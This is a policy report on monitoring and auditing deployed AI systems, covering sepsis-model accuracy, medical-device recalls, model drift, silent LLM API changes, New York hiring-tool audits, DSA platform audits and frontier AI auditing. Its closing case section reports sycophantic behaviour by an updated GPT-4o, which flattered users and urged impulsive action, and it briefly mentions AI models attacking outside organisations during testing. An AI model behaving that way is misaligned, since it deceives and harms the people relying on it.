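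The two accuracy figures differ mainly because they measure different things. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored scores from after clinicians had acted, when a warning is of little use. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was not the one that matters to patients. A provider could make a similar choice when deciding what to measure under Article 72 of the AI Act.

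The model's accuracy also varied widely between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* calculated a pooled AUROC of 0.65, close to Michigan's, but *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites results ranging from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. If Epic had monitored only the average, it would not have known at which hospitals the model was almost useless.

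Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The old version kept running in the background, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and did better at every site.

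Even so, at a threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the new model flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases fell into this gap, and the accuracy figures exclude them.

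The alerts may also have affected the evidence. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could be counted as correct even if the patient did not have sepsis. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small.

By Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, while 95 had the new one. Researchers had published evidence of the fault four years earlier, and Epic had released a better version three years earlier. Article 20 of the AI Act would require a correction only if the provider had reason to think that poor accuracy at some hospitals breached the Act.

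### What the reports on medical devices contain

In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again, even if nobody was harmed. The FDA's database therefore includes some near misses that Article 73 of the AI Act does not cover.

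In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied 823 AI devices and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two types of product, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the reports (63%). The four product types with the most reports account for 82% in the paper's table, which contradicts the statement in its text that more than 98% of reports came from fewer than five devices.

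Many reports lack basic facts, and reports on AI devices lack them more often than reports on medical devices in general:

| Missing information | AI devices | Medical devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether a health professional reported it | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

These gaps matter because an AI system may work well in one hospital and badly in another. If the location is missing, an investigator can't tell whether ten reports describe a problem at one hospital or at several.

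The categories can mislead too. Babic and colleagues found two reports classed as deaths, but neither gave any reason to think the device was responsible. In a third report, classed as an injury, a heart-scan service had wrongly cleared a patient because a human analyst made a mistake.

Reports on individual patients cannot reveal some failures. Suppose a device tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, and only 30 turn out to have it. No single prediction is clearly a malfunction, because about 20 of the patients would not have the disease even if the predictions were accurate, so the fault is visible only when the results are combined. Babic and colleagues therefore suggest that manufacturers also send the FDA quarterly updates on changes in their data and in how people use their devices. In the EU, the monitoring required by Article 72 could detect this kind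 of fault, but incident reports under Article 73 probably would not.

### Recalls, and why few reports do not mean a safe device

AI medical devices have a fairly good reported safety record. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of those cleared by July 2023 had adverse-event reports and 5.8% had been recalled. Both rates were lower than for other devices cleared through the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one.

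This doesn't mean AI devices are safer. The FDA's database does not record how often people use a device, so ten reports might come from a thousand uses or ten million. Doctors who find a tool useless may ignore it rather than report it. A conscientious manufacturer may file more reports than a careless one. Babic and colleagues found only two reports on a system for monitoring patients' heart rates remotely, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

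Recalls provide a more direct test of whether an absence of reported problems is reassuring. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43 by August 2024. For 22 of those 43, about half, the researchers found no adverse-event report in the FDA's database and no safety notice from the regulators of 18 European countries. They searched by product and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some reports or notices.

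Reports provide some information when they exist. Manufacturers recalled 8 of the 16 devices that appeared in both the American and European sources, but only 22 of the 826 that appeared in neither. However, this comparison is partly circular, because a European safety notice describes a corrective action to users, and that action may be the recall itself.

Recalls also tend to come early. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. That comparison is a little unfair, because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall. After allowing for this, the researchers estimated that about 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year and another 3.1%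 in the next two years combined. Ren and colleagues, who timed each device's recall instead of counting every recall separately, found a median time to recall of 458 days.

These early recalls are good evidence that checks before release miss faults. Many of the recalled devices had gone through few such checks, and devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall in Lee and colleagues' analysis. This link may have other causes, since publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for 92% of recalls.

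Recall data are much weaker evidence about monitoring. A closely watched product may have more recalls than its rival because it is worse, or because its maker is better at finding faults. To measure what monitoring catches, researchers would need a comparison group. For example, they could randomly assign some hospitals to start monthly accuracy checks a year before others, then compare how soon each group found problems. None of the device studies above had such a design, nor did the sepsis studies. Michigan's researchers found a serious fault by looking for it, but nobody knows how many hospitals with routine monitoring would have found it, or how soon.

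### How models age

A model can also lose accuracy without any fault that would justify a recall, because conditions change from those reflected in its training data. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested how common this is using 32 datasets on hospital waiting times, flight delays, weather and share prices. In each simulated deployment, they trained a model on one year of data, tested it a random time later, and divided its error by its error at launch. They repeated this 20,000 times, with four common types of model.

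Performance declined with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. Some models declined slowly, while others worked well for a year and then failed abruptly. On one dataset, a neural network failed this way, but a simple linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. In other cases, the typical error barely changed while the worst errors grew.

The 91% figure should be treated with some caution. The 32 datasets are far from independent, since they include 15 US airports and 11 companies' shares. The researchers also left out data with abrupt changes, which probably makes the figure too low for ordinary use. More importantly, a model's error can rise because the later period is harder to predict. A share-price model trained in a calm year will do worse in a crisis, but a model trained the day before the crisis might also do worse. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) avoids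 this problem by comparing a model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated every month. The gap between them widened over time, which is better evidence that the older model had gone out of date.

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, tested many model designs on a century of American school portraits, a decade of online reviews and 25 years of research abstracts. The models that were most accurate on data from their own period tended to lose accuracy fastest, because they relied on details that soon changed. Models built on large pretrained systems were less accurate at first but declined more gradually. A provider that chooses the model that scores best at launch may therefore be choosing the one that most needs monitoring.

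A model whose performance declines slowly can still be inaccurate. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) tested models on hospital records. One method lost only 1.8% of its performance over eight years at a second hospital system, but it had the lowest worst-case accuracy to begin with. A model trained on a single year's data lost 11.5% in two years. The CV-sorter's maker should therefore monitor the product's current accuracy as well as how much that accuracy has changed since launch.

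### Language models that change under the same name

The models in these experiments stayed the same while the world changed. But a language model that a company rents online can change while keeping the same name, because the supplier may replace it, compress it to save money or alter the software that runs it.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in 189 *endpoints*, online addresses at which a company serves a particular model. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first words of its reply. Because these probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, they flagged a change only if the shift was large and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual variation.

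They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. All but three involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay fixed because anyone can download them. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

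Most of these detections remain suspicions because the companies have not confirmed them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, produced firmer evidence. It looked for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words. Even a tiny change to the model can make one of those words clearly more likely, so the test needs only the model's text, not its probabilities, which just 23% of the endpoints surveyed in the earlier study revealed. Over 23 days, the researchers found 8 lasting changes among 53 endpoints. A public log from the supplier Together AI confirmed one of them, showing that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

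Eight changes in 23 days would be about 2.4 per endpoint per year, well above the earlier figure. But the second study covered only fairly cheap services over a short period, so the difference doesn't show that silent changes are becoming more common.

Neither method shows whether a change made the model better or worse. One of the 37 suspected changes probably affected only how the service split text into pieces. A supplier could also recognise the test prompts and answer them from a saved copy. The researchers had to make changes themselves to find out how often their tests would miss a real one. After a single step of extra training on one example, the 2026 method still achieved an AUROC of 0.87.

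Suppliers can overlook changes too. Chauvin and colleagues note that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them. At the peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to one model.

These results expose a weakness in the CV-sorter's monitoring plan, which has the firm test a new language model before each release. The plan works only if the firm knows the model is new. Otherwise the firm cannot judge whether there has been a substantial modification, and it may look in the applicants' CVs for the cause of an odd ranking. Running a fixed set of test CVs every day would help, as would a contract that requires the supplier to announce changes. *You've Changed* (2025) suggests that developers share the cost through community-run observatories, which would collect and publish models' answers.

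### What companies publish about real use

Companies that run AI services see much more than outsiders can learn from test prompts. Some publish part of what they see, as statistics on how people use their products or accounts of misuse they have stopped. OpenAI, for example, used its own monitoring to estimate how many messages to ChatGPT show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

Privacy limits what these publications can contain. Anthropic's tool Clio, for instance, produces aggregate patterns from conversations with Claude, and more detailed output would put users' privacy at greater risk. According to Rao and colleagues, Clio's developers acknowledge that the tool cannot establish for certain what a user intended, that its findings may not apply to other companies' products, and that chat data do not show the full effects on society.

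An outsider can check whether such a report is consistent and whether its method makes sense, but usually cannot repeat the analysis because the conversations are private. Researchers can independently study public collections of real chatbot conversations, such as WildChat. But the users in these collections may differ from a company's ordinary customers, so researchers cannot use them to confirm a particular company's figures.

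Counts of misuse are particularly hard to interpret. If a company bans twice as many accounts for fraud as the year before, fraud may have doubled or the company may have become better at detecting it. The count also leaves out everything the monitor missed. To make the figure useful, the company would have to publish how much traffic it checked, how it chose what to check, and how often its monitor caught known examples. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that developers publish little about how they respond to breaches of their rules, or whether users can appeal.

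The NIST report, which also reviews 87 papers, suggests that companies themselves often have incomplete information about the AI systems they build or use. A model's developer may not know what a customer's product does with the model's answers, while the customer can't inspect the model's inner workings. Logs may contain personal data that neither can lawfully share. Employees also use AI through personal accounts, so a recruiter at the supermarket chain could paste CVs into a chatbot without the chain having any record of it. Asking users for feedback provides only some of the missing information because, as one workshop participant warned, people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

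Companies have reasons not to fill these gaps in public. Participants described a lack of incentives to report incidents, and publishing a fault can expose a company to lawsuits or help its competitors. For general-purpose models, the Commission could use its power to request information to ask how a company calculated a published misuse figure and check the answer against internal records. Researchers, journalists and companies considering buying the product have no such power and must largely take the figure on trust.

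## The record of audits already required by law

New York City has required yearly audits of hiring tools since July 2023, so some employers there already pay for the kind of outside check that the AI Act does not require for the CV-sorter. The audits of large online platforms and the work of notified bodies on medical devices are two further precedents, both in European law.

### What New York's bias audits measure

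New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates that they use the tools. The law places these duties on employers, not on the companies that built the software.

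The audit is a simple calculation. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects or, if the tool gives scores, the share that scores above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest rate of any group to get its *impact ratio*. If a tool shortlists 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies as long as it publishes the figure.

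Auditors must report results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. If the supermarket chain had used its faulty CV-sorter in New York, even a perfect audit would have missed that applicants over 50 reached the shortlist at 70% of the rate of younger ones.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. It was often unclear what the ratios described. Employers that use the same tool may pool their data, so an employer can publish an audit with few or none of its own decisions. Auditors may also use test data when there are too few real cases, and in at least one audit the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator, which makes all groups look roughly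 equal whatever the tool does.

Missing data caused more trouble. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 90 of 200 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the ratio would fall to 0.72, and if it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.12. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios would be below 0.8 in the worst case, which they acknowledge is unlikely. If the applicants with missing data belonged to each group in the same proportions as the other applicants, the figure would be 28%.

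### Why a missing audit proves nothing

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 Cornell University students checked 391 employers for published audits in the autumn of 2023. The students searched as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives a CV score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and references 25%, the law applies. If the employer then raises the interview to 40% and lowers references to 20%, the score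 no longer outweighs every other criterion, and the same software may fall outside the law.

Employers make this judgement themselves and need not tell anyone. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt, has never heard of the law or is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*. Researchers can count the employers that comply but cannot calculate a compliance rate, because they do not know how many employers the law covers. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

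The published results may also be unusually favourable. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the Cornell sample were below 0.8. (The 53% in the later study is a different measure, the share of audits with at least one low ratio.) But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. The interviews cannot establish how often this happens, but clients have a clear incentive to withhold a bad result. A federal regulator or a rejected applicant could use a published ratio of 0.6 as evidence in court, while the city's fine for publishing nothing is at most $1,500 per violation per day.

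Wright and colleagues recommend tying the law's scope to a system's purpose instead of how each employer uses it. The AI Act largely does this, because Annex III lists tools intended for recruitment. Its exemption for systems that pose no significant risk has a similar weakness, since it depends partly on whether the system materially influences decisions. But providers must register any system they exempt, and the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, as CV-sorters normally do. Null compliance should therefore be a smaller problem in the Union, but it will not disappear, because private employers do not have to register the systems they use and rejected applicants will still struggle to discover that an employer failed to tell them about one.

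### What the State Comptroller found

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called the system "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

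The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about the auditors' independence and the data they used. The department had taken its list of companies from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Because the list included only employers that had published something, the review could not have caught any that had wrongly failed to publish.

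The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to train staff, track complaints and seek technical advice. But it declined to look for violations without a complaint or to study why so few people complain. These refusals matter more than the promises because applicants who have never heard of a tool will not complain about it, so an agency that waits for complaints will see little evidence of non-compliance even if it is common.

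Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so benefits from strict enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's. The City of New York has since ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, in *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026).

None of this evidence shows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. One employer told the Cornell researchers that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York. That may have protected some applicants from a biased system, but the recruiters who replaced it may also be biased, and the law does not require anyone to test for that.

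### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The Digital Services Act avoids New York's problem of scope because the European Commission names the services it covers. Under Article 37, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report. For each duty, the auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Google explains in its response to its second audit that the last two should come with recommendations and, where applicable, a timetable. The company then publishes its reply.

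Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. The table shows the results of the first two rounds, from Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* and KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026).

| | Reports of late 2024 | Reports of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services in scope | 19 | 23, of which two had not yet published |
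| Services with at least one negative opinion | 18 (all but Wikipedia) | 19 (all but Stripchat and Snapchat) |
| Duties rated positive | 72% | 79% |
| Duties rated positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Duties rated negative | 11% | 6% |

Compact overstates the evidence when it concludes from these figures that compliance has measurably improved. The percentages in each round add up to 100, so they leave out every duty on which the auditor gave no opinion. If an auditor replaces a negative opinion with no opinion, the share of negative opinions falls even if the company has changed nothing. KPMG, which counted the opinions, also audits some of these platforms.

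Some companies had yet to publish their third-round reports as of 1 December, according to Scott and Jahangir (2026) in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. They report that Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

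### Missing opinions and borrowed benchmarks

The most important duties under the Digital Services Act are in Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning harms to society such as the spread of illegal content or damage to public debate. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed the first 19 reports on these two articles. Most opinions were positive, with or without comments, and only X received negative ones. Four services (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) received no opinion because the Commission was already investigating them.

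FTI also audited X that year and found, for instance, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system contributes to the risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation, and hired BDO for the next round. BDO gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. Of the 19 companies that had been through two rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors, and X did so after the most critical report of the first round. Changing auditors is legal, and some EU laws on auditing require it periodically.

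BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong to an industry group, the European Contact Group, which advises auditors to withhold an opinion in many cases where the Commission is investigating. They argue that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that they also fear legal trouble if the Commission later disagrees with them. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds nothing in Article 37 that permits such gaps. EY left 14 provisions out of its audit of Facebook, even though it stated that the company had cooperated fully. FTI's audit of X shows that an auditor can give an opinion based on the evidence it has. An auditor that may not have seen all the evidence has good reason to state the limits of its opinion, but poor reason to withhold one on the duties that worry the regulator most.

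Auditors also avoided saying what the law requires. Article 23, for example, requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. In its audit of Facebook, EY used the law's wording as its standard and added the company's own definition where one existed. Facebook first acts at seven violations in a year, when it blocks the user for 24 hours. An auditor who accepts this definition can check whether Facebook follows its own rule, but not whether the rule is strict enough. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation.

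The auditors' approach is partly defensible, because under the Commission's own rules for these audits they must base their criteria on information that includes the platform's benchmarks. Forvis Mazars, another audit firm, told the Commission that it expected platforms and auditors to share an understanding of the criteria only by the second round, and asked for shorter reports in a comparable format. Auditors could reasonably be cautious in the first year of a vague law. But FTI set a standard for at least one vague duty when it used readability tests to check whether X's terms and conditions were in plain language. A provider under the AI Act will likewise choose its own metrics and thresholds for monitoring, so a notified body that audits only against the provider's plan would repeat EY's approach.

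The big firms promised even less on algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY said it gave no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements about TikTok and LinkedIn. This is a serious gap for the AI Act because, under the Digital Omnibus, the examination of AI built into very large platforms starts with the risk assessments and audits required by the Digital Services Act.

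The Commission is investigating X over the risk that its chatbot, Grok, produces sexual images of people without their consent. Scott and Jahangir found that X's latest risk assessment treats such images mostly as the output of AI tools elsewhere. An auditor should challenge this, but one that follows the industry group's advice might give no opinion because of the investigation. The AI Office would then start with X's own risk assessment and no auditor's opinion on it.

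Auditors will soon have to audit a service that consists almost entirely of AI. On 31 August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) describes this as a first for an AI chatbot. ChatGPT must comply by January 2027, according to *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (Slaughter and May, 2026). An audit of ChatGPT that gives no assurance about algorithms would leave out most of the product.

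### The breast implants that a notified body missed

Platform auditors have had only three rounds of audits, but notified bodies have checked medical devices under European law since the 1990s. Their best-known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. About 300,000 women received the implants, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017). The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had assessed PIP's quality management. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never inspected the implants or the business records. The French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010.

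Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV Rheinland (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, 2017). She argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes.

Irish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity* reports the court's ruling that, under the law of the time, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But once it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take steps to make sure that the manufacturer complied. Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017) explains that the court confirmed that notified bodies exist to protect patients and left the question of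 compensation to national law, so some headlines went too far in reporting that TÜV Rheinland was not liable. National courts had by then reached different conclusions about what certifiers must check, according to *PIP Breast Implants, the EU's New Approach for Goods and Market Surveillance* (2017).

A duty triggered by evidence offers weak protection against fraud, because the company under inspection controls most of the evidence. Article 20 of the AI Act has a similar weakness. It requires a provider to inform its notified body if a certified system presents a risk, but a provider that is deceiving that body is unlikely to do so.

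The Commission responded to the scandal in 2013, before the court ruled, by recommending that notified bodies make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every three years. Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported that the judgment left the need for these visits uncertain. Parliament and Council settled the matter for new devices two months later in the Medical Device Regulation, which requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years and requires the notified body to test a sample of the products or of the production process.

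Annex VII of the AI Act mentions only periodic audits. A notified body may visit a provider unannounced but is not required to. Unannounced visits would also need adapting to software, since inspecting an office reveals little about a model. For the stadium cameras, the equivalent of taking an implant off the production line would be to collect a day's biometric matches from a customer without warning and compare them with the certified version's results.

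### Who should choose, pay and check the auditor

Reformers often begin with *accreditation*, in which a public body decides who may call themselves an auditor. *Outsider Oversight*, a 2022 paper that draws on audits in other fields, also proposed a board to supervise auditors. New York's Local Law 144 shows why minimum standards would help. It requires auditors to be independent, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that they must decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An accrediting body could refuse to recognise an audit based on random scores.

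Accreditation would not have stopped PIP, because TÜV Rheinland already had official approval. Supervisors need to check the audits as well as the auditors' qualifications. The Comptroller's second look at 32 audits was small and probably cheap, and it found at least 17 potential problems where only one had been known. Repeat measurements were also among the changes that made auditors more honest in the Gujarat experiment.

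In that experiment, a central pool also paid the auditors. The Commission could apply the same idea to platforms by adding the cost of audits to the yearly supervision fee it already charges them and choosing the auditors itself. Under that arrangement, X could not have replaced FTI after a bad report. FTI criticised both X and Pornhub while working for them, so auditors paid by their clients are not always lenient, but a client can respond to a critical auditor by hiring another.

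A common pool would do less to prevent missing opinions. The firms that withheld opinions were following advice from their industry group, so most of the auditors the Commission could assign would have done the same. Without taking over the payments, the Commission could state that auditors must give an opinion during an investigation, and could explain how to describe evidence they have not seen.

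### Publication and access for researchers

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding audits that the law already required employers to publish. Some employers had replaced their old report with the new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared. The researchers recommend that companies send every audit to the regulator, which would keep them on one public website in a standard, machine-readable format. This is one of the cheapest reforms, and it would also help regulators. With such a website, New York's department could have seen at once which employers had failed to renew an audit. The researchers could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 with one from 2024.

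When companies can choose whether to publish audits, an employer with a bad result may stay silent or declare its tool exempt, as the New York evidence suggests. The Digital Services Act largely avoids this problem because everyone knows which services must publish. Under the AI Act, a notified body currently sends its audit report only to the provider. It would be sensible to also give the authority the full report and publish a short summary of what the auditor tested, on which data and with what result.

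Published reports also let others check the auditors. Holznagel could criticise Facebook's definition of "frequently" only because EY's report had revealed it. Tech Policy Press has built a searchable library of the platforms' reports, so readers can compare what companies wrote from year to year.

Independent researchers need data as well as reports. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, researchers at recognised institutions can apply for a platform's unpublished data, following detailed rules the Commission adopted in July 2025. The AI Act gives researchers no such right for high-risk systems. Outside evaluators of general-purpose models rely on the voluntary promises in the Code of Practice.

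The case for extending protected access is strong. Students and a civil rights organisation compiled the list of employers that New York's regulator used, using only public websites. Researchers with legal access to shortlisting decisions could have tested the hiring tools, under the same privacy safeguards as an auditor. A right of access should also protect researchers from lawsuits when they publish unwelcome results, because companies could otherwise silence them by threatening a costly case.

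### Assurance levels, cost and false reassurance

Developers of the most advanced models face no audit law as detailed as these. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to argue for one. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) summarises his view that AI companies should not grade their own homework.

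*Frontier AI Auditing*, an AVERI-led paper by Brundage and colleagues, recommends the lowest of its four assurance levels as a baseline for all frontier AI and the next level up as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The audits would cover the whole company, including models used only internally, information security and how the company makes safety decisions. This is broader than a notified body's audits, and it addresses a weakness of New York's law, under which an auditor may study one tool's results and never see how an employer uses them.

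Cost is the most common objection. The paper's estimate for the lowest level starts at about $300,000, which is little for a company that spends billions on computing but could ruin a small software firm. An audit of a CV-sorting tool would be much simpler and should cost far less. Local Law 144 shows that a narrow audit is practicable but can reveal little. Lawmakers could limit costs by requiring thorough audits only where a failure would do great harm, and by letting one audit of a product serve all its customers. Each employer would add a short check of its own results, because a problem at a single company may not show up in pooled figures.

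A weak audit can also be worse than none, because a buyer who trusts it might stop looking for faults. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor claiming that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the published version didn't appear to include the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it did not know the race or sex of most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had given a failing result.

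Graded levels could reduce this danger by showing how much an auditor could check. But a company at the lowest level might advertise itself as "independently audited", although an audit at that level may miss deliberate concealment of the kind PIP practised. Every published summary should therefore put the main limits of the audit next to its verdict. EY did disclose that it gave no assurance on YouTube's algorithms, but on page 7, under the heading "Inherent limitations".

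## Case reports from 2025 and 2026

Accounts of single incidents can show who first noticed a failure, how long it lasted and who decided to stop it. Audit reports such as EY's describe a company's arrangements but seldom include these details. Three recent cases are unusually well documented: a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew within days, a welfare-fraud model that Amsterdam abandoned after a live trial, and AI models that attacked outside organisations while their developers were testing them. The Act's high-risk duties applied to none of these cases, so the organisations responsible for the systems largely decided for themselves what to monitor.

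### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some relied on it for deeply personal advice.

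The fault came from training, in which developers rate a model's answers and adjust the model to make highly rated answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added ratings based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. This change and others had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main rating, which had kept flattery in check.

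The new version did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, including those on behaviour. A small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered harm by malicious users. None of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

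OpenAI's A/B test measured whether users liked the answers, and flattery can make users like them more. A larger test would probably not have helped, and might only have made OpenAI more confident. Statistical monitoring detects changes in whatever a provider chooses to measure, and in this case the measurements improved while the product got worse.

OpenAI's staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they could see a problem. That night they changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in use for roughly five days from the start of its release. OpenAI could act this fast because it ran the service itself and had kept the old version. If the CV-sorter ran on its customers' own servers, its maker would have to persuade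 each customer to switch back.

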